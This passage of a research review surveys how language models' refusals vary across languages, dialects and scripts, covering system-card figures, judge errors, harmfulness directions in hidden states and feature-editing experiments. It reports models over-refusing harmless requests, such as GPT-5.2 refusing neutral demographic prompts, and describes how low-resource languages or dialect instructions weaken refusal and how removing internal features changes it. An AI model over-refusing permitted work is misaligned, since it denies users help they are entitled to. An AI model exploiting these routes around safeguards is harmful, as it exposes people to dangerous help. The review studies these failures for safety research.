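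For refusal, then, it matters how the safety data combine language and harm. If harmful and harmless requests appear in the same proportions in every language, language does not help predict the right response, so training does not teach the model to rely on it. If the harmful requests are all in English and the harmless ones are in fifty languages, every Bengali request in the data should be answered, and the model could learn the kind of rule that Wang and colleagues planted. If all the data are in English, they contain no contrast between languages. The model might still refuse less often in Bengali, but that would be because its refusal training did not carry over to Bengali, not because it had learned to treat Bengali as a reason to comply.

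## How deployed models answer the same request in other languages and dialects

If refusal training carries over badly to a language, a model should comply with more harmful requests in that language than in English. Anyone with access to the model can test this without seeing its hidden states. In results from 2026, some models are slightly less safe outside English, others are slightly safer but refuse more harmless requests, and one treats seven languages almost identically.

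### Figures from developers

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its safety tests. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) break the results down by language. In the table below, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful response, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. A response to a harmful request counts as harmless if it does not help with the harm, even if it is not a refusal.

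| Model (card) | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (Feb.) | 1.40 / 0.04 | 1.81 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.14 | 1.54 / 0.09 | 2.91 / 0.08 | 1.96 / 0.06 | 2.08 / 0.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Feb.) | 1.00 / 0.04 | 1.21 / 0.43 | 1.61 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 1.64 / 0.30 | 1.05 / 0.21 | 1.61 / 0.26 |
| Opus 4.5 (Feb.) | 0.52 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 1.35 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.18 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.92 | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 1.49 |
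| Opus 4.6 (April) | 1.63 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 1.09 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 1.11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (April) | 2.00 / 0.25 | 1.07 / 0.49 | 1.64 / 0.37 | 1.71 / 0.24 | 1.22 / 0.43 | 1.96 / 0.27 | 0.68 / 0.83 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 2.36 / 0.03 | 2.10 / 0.05 | 2.47 / 0.08 | 2.22 / 0.04 | 1.99 / 0.08 | 2.03 / 0.05 | 1.94 / 0.06 |

Rows from different cards are not comparable because Anthropic changed the tests between cards. For example, Opus 4.6's rate of harmful responses in English was 0.89 percent in February and 1.63 percent in April.

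Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did best in English on both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests, though Haiku gave harmful responses no more often in French. Both models seem slightly worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in other languages. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful responses most often in English, but refused harmless requests more often in Arabic and Hindi. They seem more cautious in those two languages rather than better at recognising harm. Opus 4.6 gave harmful responses more than five times as often in English as in Arabic, and refused harmless requests almost three times as often in Arabic as in English.

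The differences between languages in Mythos Preview's results could be due to chance. Its overall rate has a margin of error of 0.12 percentage points, so the margin for one of the seven languages should be about √7 times as large, or 0.32 points. The languages with the highest and lowest rates of harmful responses are only 0.53 points apart.

These gaps are all small, but the test is easy. Anthropic describes it as saturated, meaning recent models score too close to perfect for the results to be very informative. Anthropic also wrote harder requests, but ran them only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5 percent of the harder harmless requests, compared with 0.04 percent of the ordinary English ones. Differences between languages could therefore be larger on harder requests.

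Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers the same seven languages but pools them in its main results. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53 percent with the one used on Anthropic's website. Pooling can hide much worse performance in one language. For example, harmful-response rates of 3 percent in six languages and 19 percent in the seventh would average about 5.3 percent. The system prompt made a bigger difference than language does anywhere in the table, so comparisons between languages need to use the same system prompt.

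Other developers' summaries are less informative. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a single figure for multilingual safety, which combines several languages and measures the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes safer answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not break that comparison down by language.

### Independent tests

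AI safety institutes and similar government offices from eight countries and the European Union ran a joint test in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open models from 2024. The English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, and the institutes translated all or part of it into the nine other languages. Human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

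The average rate of acceptable responses was 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other; the report does not identify which is which. Both models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but all languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of English. The models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

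A model can give acceptable responses at similar overall rates in two languages and still differ between them on individual requests. About as many requests got an acceptable response only in English as only in Cantonese. Some of these differences may be random, because the reported results come from a single run per language.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a much larger difference in unnecessary refusals when it gave models neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. About 62 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Since there was no good reason to refuse these prompts, GPT-5.2 behaved better in Swahili than in English, the opposite of what Opus 4.6 did in Arabic and Hindi.

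### Four other explanations for a gap

A difference between languages in such tests does not have to come from the surface form itself. At least four other things can cause it:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model understands one language poorly | Keep only requests that the model can explain correctly in both languages |
| The translation changes the request | Have independent native speakers check that the versions match, or convert the script by a fixed rule |
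| Cultures or laws differ on what is harmful | Have people from each place rate the requests first, and keep those on which they agree |
| The judge makes more errors in one language | Have native speakers grade a sample in every language, and correct for the judge's errors |

The joint test encountered all four problems. The models produced more meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Such text doesn't help someone making a harmful request, so a model that understands a language poorly can appear safe in it. Machine translations into Cantonese often contained Mandarin and needed heavy editing. One copyright prompt was no longer a valid test in Canada because the copyright had expired there.

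The institutes also had a third language model grade the responses. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese responses, 15.0 percent of Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5 percent of English ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge model accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Vij and colleagues also report that the models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a judge that looks for explicit refusals might miss some of the refusals in those languages.

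Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful responses is r, the judge will report

observed rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

If 10 percent of a model's responses are harmful in both English and Japanese, a judge that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones in English but 60 percent in Japanese, and never flags a harmless one, will report rates of 9.5 and 6 percent. Japanese will look safer although the model is equally safe in both languages. False alarms matter more when harmful responses are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged one more of every hundred harmless responses in English than in Arabic, that would explain most of the gap between those two languages for Opus 4.6. Once native speakers have graded enough responses to estimate how often the judge catches harmful responses and flags harmless ones in each language,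 the true rate can be calculated from the reported one.

### The same content in two dialects

Comparing two dialects of a well-supported language avoids some of these problems, because the model probably understands both. The matched-guise test, which sociolinguists developed to study people's attitudes, suits this comparison. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects, typically from one bilingual speaker, and rate the speaker's character. Because the content and voice are the same, any difference in the ratings must come from the language or dialect.

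Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise design to language models in 2024. They showed models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then asked what the author was like. The prompts did not mention race. The models associated the African American English versions with more negative traits, and in hypothetical trials they convicted those speakers more often and sentenced them to death more often.

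Later studies vary the design. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models rated the two versions together than when they rated them separately. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to housing decisions and to two Nigerian varieties of English, using 260 sentences in four versions each. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so the wording may partly reflect how the model imitates Nigerian English rather than how Nigerians write it.

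Dialect could also affect automated judges. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models labeled 35 pairs of short texts, some of them for toxicity and anger. Each pair had the same content in standard and African American English. The analysis subtracted one version's average rating from the other's within each pair, which cancels out the effect of the topic. The same comparison would show whether a judge in a safety test rates text differently because of its dialect.

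These studies measure judgements about people, which do not necessarily predict refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measured refusals directly, comparing prompts that stated the user's identity with prompts in which only the instruction was written in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Refusals fell almost to zero with the dialect instructions, and the odds of refusal were 99.88 percent lower than with a stated identity. For example, if a model refused 20 percent of prompts with a stated identity, it would refuse about 0.03 percent of prompts with a dialect instruction.

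That figure does not establish what *Dialect vs Demographics* calls a "Dialect Jailbreak", because stating the user's identity may itself have made the models refuse more often. To isolate the effect of dialect, the dialect prompt should be compared with the same instruction in standard English and no stated identity. The paper's concern about weaker safeguards also centres on topics such as politics and religion, where answering may often be right.

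Dialect is also evidence about the writer, so a model that changes its answer might be responding to its guess about who is writing rather than to the spelling or grammar. Models may also adapt their general manner to the language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarises Anthropic research in which Claude was warm and reassuring in Hindi, rigorous in English and Russian, and brief and deferential in Arabic. Brief answers have less room for harmful detail, which might contribute to Claude's low rate of harmful responses in Arabic, although nobody has shown this.

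### The same request in two alphabets

Comparing the same request in two common scripts of one language would give an even closer match. A Serbian request can be written in Cyrillic or Latin without a translator, and its legal and cultural context stays the same. None of the behavioural tests above compares refusals across scripts in this way. The choice of alphabet can still hint at a writer's background or politics, but probably less strongly than a dialect does.

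Such a test should compare the model's responses to the two versions of each request, not just the overall refusal rates. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, each written in both alphabets. It refuses 950 in both, 30 only in Latin script, 10 only in Cyrillic and 10 in neither, so the refusal rates are 98 and 96 percent. Only the 40 requests with different outcomes provide evidence about the effect of the script. If the script made no difference, those 40 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time.

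### What behaviour can establish

A well-controlled test of this kind can show that changing the surface form changes the response, but not why. Suppose again that a model refuses any request that scores above 6 for harmfulness. It could become more cautious in Arabic because every Arabic request scores one point higher, or because its threshold for Arabic is 5 instead of 6. Every response would be the same in both cases, so no number of prompts could distinguish them. In a commercial product, the difference might instead come from outside the model, because developers often add separate filters that block some requests.

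*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that GPT-5.2's refusals come from matching English surface patterns instead of detecting sensitive concepts, but acknowledges that its experiments could not inspect the mechanism. The results would look the same if the model did detect sensitive concepts, but less strongly in Swahili. Measuring how strongly a model represents harm in each language requires access to its hidden states.

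## Why refusal falls in some languages when harm is still recognised

In open models, researchers can measure how harmful a request appears in the hidden states as well as whether the model refuses it. In the low-resource languages tested so far, refusal falls steeply, but harmful and harmless requests usually remain distinguishable in the hidden states. The model therefore often answers despite having some information about the harm. The cause is less clear. The language itself could lower the measured harmfulness, the model could represent the request's meaning less accurately, or the harm could be represented but fail to trigger a refusal.

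### Refusal and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

The most direct study is *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026). They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, translated mostly with Google Translate. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1 percent of its pages and low-resource languages less than 0.1 percent. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

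| Requests refused | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful, Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful, average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless, average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as a refusal or not. People agreed with its labels on 92.5 percent of 600 answers in low-resource languages, and most of its errors were labelling other answers as refusals. The low refusal rates for harmful requests barely change with a second judge, which covers four of the six low-resource languages. Results for single languages are less reliable. For example, Llama refused 57 percent of harmful requests in Japanese by GPT-4o-mini's labels, but 95 percent by a third judge's.

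To measure how harmful a request looks to the model, Aziz and colleagues averaged the last-token hidden states of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is the harmfulness direction v. The harmfulness score of a request x is the projection of its hidden state on this direction:

s(x) = v · h(x)

They took the states from a middle layer where removing the direction v greatly weakened refusal in the high-resource languages, so v affects the model's behaviour there. They then scored the requests in the other languages, which they had not used to compute v. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the model rarely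 refused.

But harmful requests had lower scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding a multiple of v to the hidden states often restored refusal, though low-resource languages needed a larger multiple. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models mostly represent the harm but fail to act on it.

### Offset and shrinkage

A harmfulness score can fall in two ways that have different causes. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 on average and harmless ones 2, that individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2, and that the model refuses everything above 6. In two other languages, the average for harmful requests is only 5:

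| | Harmful, average | Harmless, average | Gap | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | 8 | 98% | 2% |
| Language with an offset | 5 | −3 | 8 | 31% | 0% |
| Language with shrinkage | 5 | 1 | 4 | 31% | 1% |

An offset lowers every score by 5, and the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as it does in English. Shrinkage halves both averages and the gap between them, but individual scores vary as much as before. The harmful requests look identical in the two languages, so distinguishing the patterns requires comparing the harmless ones.

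A language vector could cause the offset. In the additive model, a hidden state combines a shift for the meaning, the language vector r(l) and a leftover. If the leftover is zero, moving a request from English to language l changes its score by

v · (r(l) − r(English))

This is −5 for every request in the example. The language vector moves harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, so it cannot shrink the gap between them. Any shrinkage must come from the leftover term, and the obvious reason for that term to be large is the model's weaker understanding of the language.

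The two patterns also need different repairs. Adding 5 to every score in the offset language restores the English scores. In the language with shrinkage, the same addition raises harmful requests to 10 but harmless ones to 6, so the model would refuse half of the harmless requests.

However, an offset would not prove that surface form is the cause, because poor understanding might also lower all scores. A language vector averages over everything the model does with texts in that language, including misunderstanding them.

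### Which pattern the models show

Aziz and colleagues report that harmful scores move down in all three models but do not say whether harmless scores do too, so their results do not establish whether the scores are offset or shrunk. Their description of low-resource scores as "smaller in magnitude" sounds more like shrinkage, but the high AUCs are compatible with both. In the example, the AUC is 0.998 in the offset language and 0.92 in the language with shrinkage, so a language can lose half its gap and keep an AUC well above 0.85.

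Under either pattern in the example, models should refuse harmless requests less often in other languages than in English, and under an offset they should almost never refuse them. Instead, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 1.1 percent in high-resource languages to 9.8 percent in low-resource ones. The scores may be more scattered in low-resource languages, which would count against a pure offset. But some of these refusals may have nothing to do with harm. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) checked 128 answers from models he had steered towards refusal. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of the supposed refusals were replies that showed uncertainty about the language.

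The evidence of shrinkage is clearer in Sarvam-30B, the model for Indian languages in whose middle layers a linear probe cannot identify the language. Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English and five Indian languages. At layer 11, the average states for harmful and harmless requests were 37.4 apart in English and between 22 and 25 apart in the other languages, or 59 to 67 percent of the English distance. A probe for harm was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. These figures do not rule out an additional offset, because the distance between two averages does not determine where they lie.

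Both patterns appear along a related direction in a larger model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. For each language they computed an "assistant axis", the difference between the model's average state when it answers as itself and its average state when it plays a role, such as a soldier or a hacker. In languages with less web text, the model's ordinary state tends to lie lower on the English axis (a rank correlation of 0.83 with the language's share of Common Crawl), and the language's own axis tends to be shorter (0.90). English was the only language in which the model's ordinary state lay above a threshold on this axis that earlier researchers had proposed for keeping a model in its assistant role.

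These measurements cover ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so they do not show that harmfulness scores behave the same way. Chinese is an exception to the trend, with the longest axis of the 31 languages.

Most likely, both patterns occur, in proportions that vary with the model and the language. An obvious test is to remove the language vector from harmful requests and measure refusal again. Refusal should recover if the problem is an offset from the language vector, but not if it is shrinkage. No published experiment seems to have done this.

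### How much a high score says about understanding

A harmfulness score can be high even when the model has understood little of the request, because a single word for a weapon may be enough to raise it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested comprehension separately and reported that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2 percent of English requests, but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent of requests in four lower-resource languages. The models in Aziz and colleagues' study are in the same size range.

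Comprehension this poor can make a safety test overstate or understate a model's safety. That study's judge counted any answer without harmful help as harmless, even if the model had misunderstood the request, and the models gave harmful help less often in the lower-resource languages (52.7 percent) than in English (64.3 percent). The judge in Aziz and colleagues' study counted garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse, so some of the missing refusals in their results may be nonsense rather than harmful help.

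The choice of harmless requests also matters. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from a general collection of instructions and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so the direction may partly detect differences in topic and style. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used more closely matched requests, such as one for a letter encouraging violence and one for a letter encouraging peace, and trained new probes in each of 18 languages. The probes detected harm easily in most languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu they came close to chance in the late layers of all three models. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in Yoruba in the middle layers. Both results could be right if the signal fades with depth, or Aziz and colleagues' less closely matched requests could have made the task too easy.

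Ifebi and colleagues also treat refusal as a threshold. They ask whether a language falls short of it because the model represents harm weakly or because a good representation does not lead to refusal. Most cases were a mixture of the two. They found no case of the failure that Aziz and colleagues consider typical, in which the representation of harm is intact and only the refusal signal fails. The classification depends on where one sets the cutoffs, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

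### Correcting the threshold

If the harm is readable and the scores are merely too low, a correction calibrated for each language should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues built one that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and trained a classifier on the ten-dimensional subspace they span. They then adjusted the classifier for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The method adds v to the hidden state when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes v otherwise.

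They measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without examples from the language | Classifier with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

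With the examples, the models refused 67.2 percent of harmful requests and 12.7 percent of harmless ones. The better of two earlier steering methods, given the same data, reached a selectivity of 33.6. This is a weak comparison, since that method did no better on average than leaving the models unchanged. The correction had almost no effect on performance on general knowledge questions in the four low-resource languages where Aziz and colleagues could test it.

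Llama got worse without examples from the target language and much better with them, so its scores need recalibrating. In Gemma, a classifier adjusted to one low-resource language worked almost as well in the other five (an average F1 of 0.91 in both cases). The drop was larger in Qwen, from 0.84 to 0.79, and larger still in Llama, from 0.80 to 0.63. Aziz and colleagues found no consistent pattern by script or language family. If each language's vector produced a different offset, an adjustment for Swahili should not work for Burmese. The cause of Gemma's lower scores therefore seems to be common to low-resource languages. It could be weaker understanding or a component that their language vectors share.

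The requests that the corrected models still failed to refuse differ from model to model:

| Model | Harmful requests still not refused | Of these, classifier missed the harm | Of these, no refusal even after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Gemma almost always refuses once the method has recognised the harm, but two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures come after recognition. The classifier recognised 83.6 percent of harmful requests in Amharic, yet Qwen refused fewer than half of all harmful Amharic requests. Neither an offset nor shrinkage explains this by itself, because the method has already raised the score. The method adds the same amount in every language, and that amount may have been too small. Qwen may also have produced garbled text that the judge did not count as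 a refusal, or something later in the network may fail.

### The dispute over a shared refusal direction

Aziz and colleagues' correction relies on a direction from high-resource languages also working in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provided the first evidence for this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which also introduced the set of translated requests that Aziz and colleagues later extended. Wang, Wang and colleagues compute the direction in the same way, as the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, but call it the refusal direction.

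The models' refusal directions for 14 languages were nearly parallel. Removing the English direction greatly weakened refusal in the other languages, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had a similar effect. Adding a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmful requests in most languages. Yoruba was the main exception. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B still answered 28 percent of harmful Yoruba requests, down from 58 percent, but none in most other languages.

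Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weak separation, meaning that harmful and harmless requests form less distinct groups outside English. Their figures fit this explanation poorly in two of the three models they cover. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score for the two groups was 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, so the groups were more distinct in Yoruba. Yet Llama answered 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal, while Gemma fitted the explanation. An offset would explain the reversal, because moving both groups by the same amount leaves the silhouette score unchanged but takes the harmful requests below the refusal threshold.

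Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir, which is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian:

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Refused after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
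| English | 95% | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% | 0.046 |

Here the separation does roughly follow the refusal rates, and the low scores for Tajik and Bashkir suggest shrinkage or greater scatter rather than a pure offset. The English direction still affects refusal in both languages, although adding it only partly restores refusal. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik do much worse. Ivanova found that removing them did not reliably weaken refusal in any language, including their own, after allowing for how rarely the model refused in Bashkir and Tajik to begin with.

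The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues claimed universality only for languages in which the model already refuses reliably, and Ivanova's results for English and Belarusian are consistent with that. It is unclear why the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail. The model might represent harm differently in those languages, or the directions could be poor estimates. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. If Ivanova kept this step, few Bashkir or Tajik requests would have been left to average. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that a direction computed from a few examples in a low-resource language usually worked less well than the direction from a high-resource language with an adjusted threshold. The low-resource direction improved as they added examples.

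The choice of layer may matter too. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction matched English best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. Translation errors could also blur the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which helps least with Bashkir.

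Other results are mixed. According to Yoo and colleagues, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found that the English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages. Faruna raised refusal in four African languages with the English direction, but not in Arabic. The Arabic result is doubtful because Faruna's unmodified Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11 percent of harmful Arabic requests, whereas Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5 percent in the same model.

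The method of comparison also affects how similar the directions look. Ifebi and colleagues compared probe weights and found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and other high-resource languages, and nearly 90 degrees between English and the lowest-resource ones. Kompella and Mahajan compared differences of means in Sarvam-30B and found a cosine similarity of 0.90 (about 26 degrees) between English and the Indian languages. The use of probes probably explains part of this discrepancy, since the direction that best separates two groups can differ a lot from the direction from one group's mean to the other's.

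### From harm to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B shows what might go wrong after a model has recognised harm. Its harm directions for the five Indian languages have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and are even closer to each other than to the English direction. But the model needs more than one step to turn this shared signal into a refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to the hidden state at layer 10 during a single pass through the network. This made refusal words more likely under the logit lens at that layer, but the effect disappeared by layer 18, the last layer. When they added the direction again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and 4 percent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 percent of the harmful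 cases. The harm direction therefore influences refusal, but its effect builds up as the model generates its response.

This may be because Sarvam-30B reasons in writing before it answers. Even when the request is in an Indian language, 90 to 95 percent of the characters in its reasoning are plain Latin letters and symbols, and Kompella and Mahajan describe the reasoning as English. Much of the decision may therefore take place in English text the model has written. Models that answer without reasoning in writing first may work differently.

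They next compared the hidden states of refused and answered requests. The difference was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Neither observation is strong evidence for a separate refusal mechanism, because unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular and the residual stream grows with depth. An estimate of how much each block contributes to words of refusal is more informative. In the last layer, the feed-forward experts push strongly towards refusal and the attention block pushes almost as strongly against it.

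Interventions support this account. Halving the output of the last attention block turned 54 percent of the answered harmful requests into refusals, affected only 1 of 35 harmless requests, and raised perplexity on ordinary text by 9 percent. Doubling the output of the experts more than doubled perplexity and degraded the answers. Editing only the individual attention heads that seemed responsible had no effect. These experiments show which parts of the network can change refusal, but they do not explain why refusal differs between languages. The contributions are averages over refused requests, so they do not show whether attention opposes refusal more strongly in Hindi than in English.

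The proposed explanation for the language gap is that the model's later layers use different experts for different languages. Each layer except the first has 128 experts, and the model sends every token to six of them. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan selected the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. The average Jaccard overlap between the English set and the sets for the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11, or about six shared experts out of ten. At layer 18 it was 0.03, slightly below the 0.04 expected by chance. The model seems to recognise harm with largely the same experts in every language, but to process it with different ones just before the output. Refusal could therefore fail in Hindi because Hindi requests reach experts that never learned to produce it.

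Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate mechanism, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The overlap is a correlation, and they did not test whether sending Hindi requests through the English experts restored refusal. If harm hardly affects the choice of experts in the last layer, the ten highest correlations there would be mostly noise, and noisy sets would overlap at chance level even without any language-specific machinery. The last layers also have to produce words in a particular language, so experts might diverge there for almost any kind of content. However, the experts that distinguish categories of harm still overlapped at about three times the chance level in layer 18, so the divergence is not equally complete for all kinds of content.

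Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, has the same rise and fall in expert overlap. It also has the safety gap, answering 28 percent of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7 percent in English. A useful comparison would be a language in which such a model refuses as reliably as in English. If the experts used for that language diverge just as much from those used for English, the divergence alone cannot explain why refusal fails.

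## Testing whether safety and language can be separated

If a model represents safety and language separately, changing one should not affect the other. Several teams have edited the parts of a model that affect refusal and checked whether it still answers in the right language. Others have trained models to refuse in a few languages and checked whether they also refuse in others.

### Measuring the overlap

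The most detailed study of the first kind is Upadhyaya and Sikdar's *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions about harmful uses of technology. The questions were in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was harmful.

At every layer, Upadhyaya and Sikdar split the hidden state at the question's last token into SAE features and computed the mutual information between each feature and the verdict on whether the answer was harmful. For each language and layer, they kept the five features that best predicted harmful answers, which they call harm features, and the five that best predicted harmless ones. They similarly chose five language features, the ones that best distinguished that language from the other seven.

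Safety-language entanglement is the similarity between these sets. Each SAE feature i adds to the residual stream along a direction wᵢ. For a set A of safety features and a set B of language features,

entanglement(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The formula takes each safety feature's similarity to its closest language feature and averages these values. If one of the five safety features is also a language feature and the other four are perpendicular to all the language features, the score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.2. Random directions in Llama would score about 0.02.

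For harm features, entanglement peaked in the last third of the layers in Llama and Qwen, with averages of 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma, entanglement fell to between 0.08 and 0.13 in the late layers.

The scores for Llama and Qwen are far above those for random directions, but SAE features from the same layer might resemble each other more than random directions do. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compare each score with scores from the model's other layers, not with scores for randomly chosen features. The contrast with Gemma is also uncertain because the models' SAEs were trained differently. Google trained Gemma's SAEs on the version of the model from before instruction training, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the SAEs for Llama and Qwen themselves, with two to seven times as many features as Gemma's.

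Another problem is that the harm features may represent compliance rather than harm. Nearly all the questions invite a harmful answer, so a feature may predict such an answer only because it shows that the model is about to comply. In the late layers, the last token's state largely determines the first word of the answer. A feature that promotes the Hindi for "here are some steps" would predict both a harmful answer and the use of Hindi, and would raise the entanglement score even if the decision to comply did not depend on language.

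The paper contradicts itself on which features are more entangled with language. Its results section says that harm features become more tied to language with depth in Llama and Qwen, but its discussion says that harmless features are the more language-dependent ones in these models. The reported figures fit the first statement better. In Llama's late layers, harm features are well above the model's average entanglement, and harmless features are slightly below it. The paper therefore provides little support for the discussion's conclusion that refusal is harder to transfer between languages than harm detection.

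### Editing safety features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar next changed these features while the models generated the first 100 tokens of their answers. In one edit they set features to zero, and in another they amplified them. In a third, they removed the harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with the Chinese ones.

| Model, language of the question | Edit | Similarity | Harmful answers | Change in lines in the right language | Fully fluent answers |
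|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | Remove harm features | 0.518 | 27.2% → 8.2% | large drop | 76% |
| Qwen, Hindi | Remove harm features | 0.541 | 50.9% → 19.6% | large drop | 79% |
| Gemma, Hindi | Remove harm features | 0.041 | 10.9% → 7.5% | little change | 95% |
| Llama, German | Amplify harmless features | 0.093 | 28.3% → 16.2% | −6 points | 92% |
| Gemma, Arabic | Amplify harm features | 0.160 | 4.7% → 8.8% | −3 points | not reported |
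| Llama, Vietnamese | Swap in Chinese features | 0.028 | 26.5% → 20.1% | −0.4 points | 98% |
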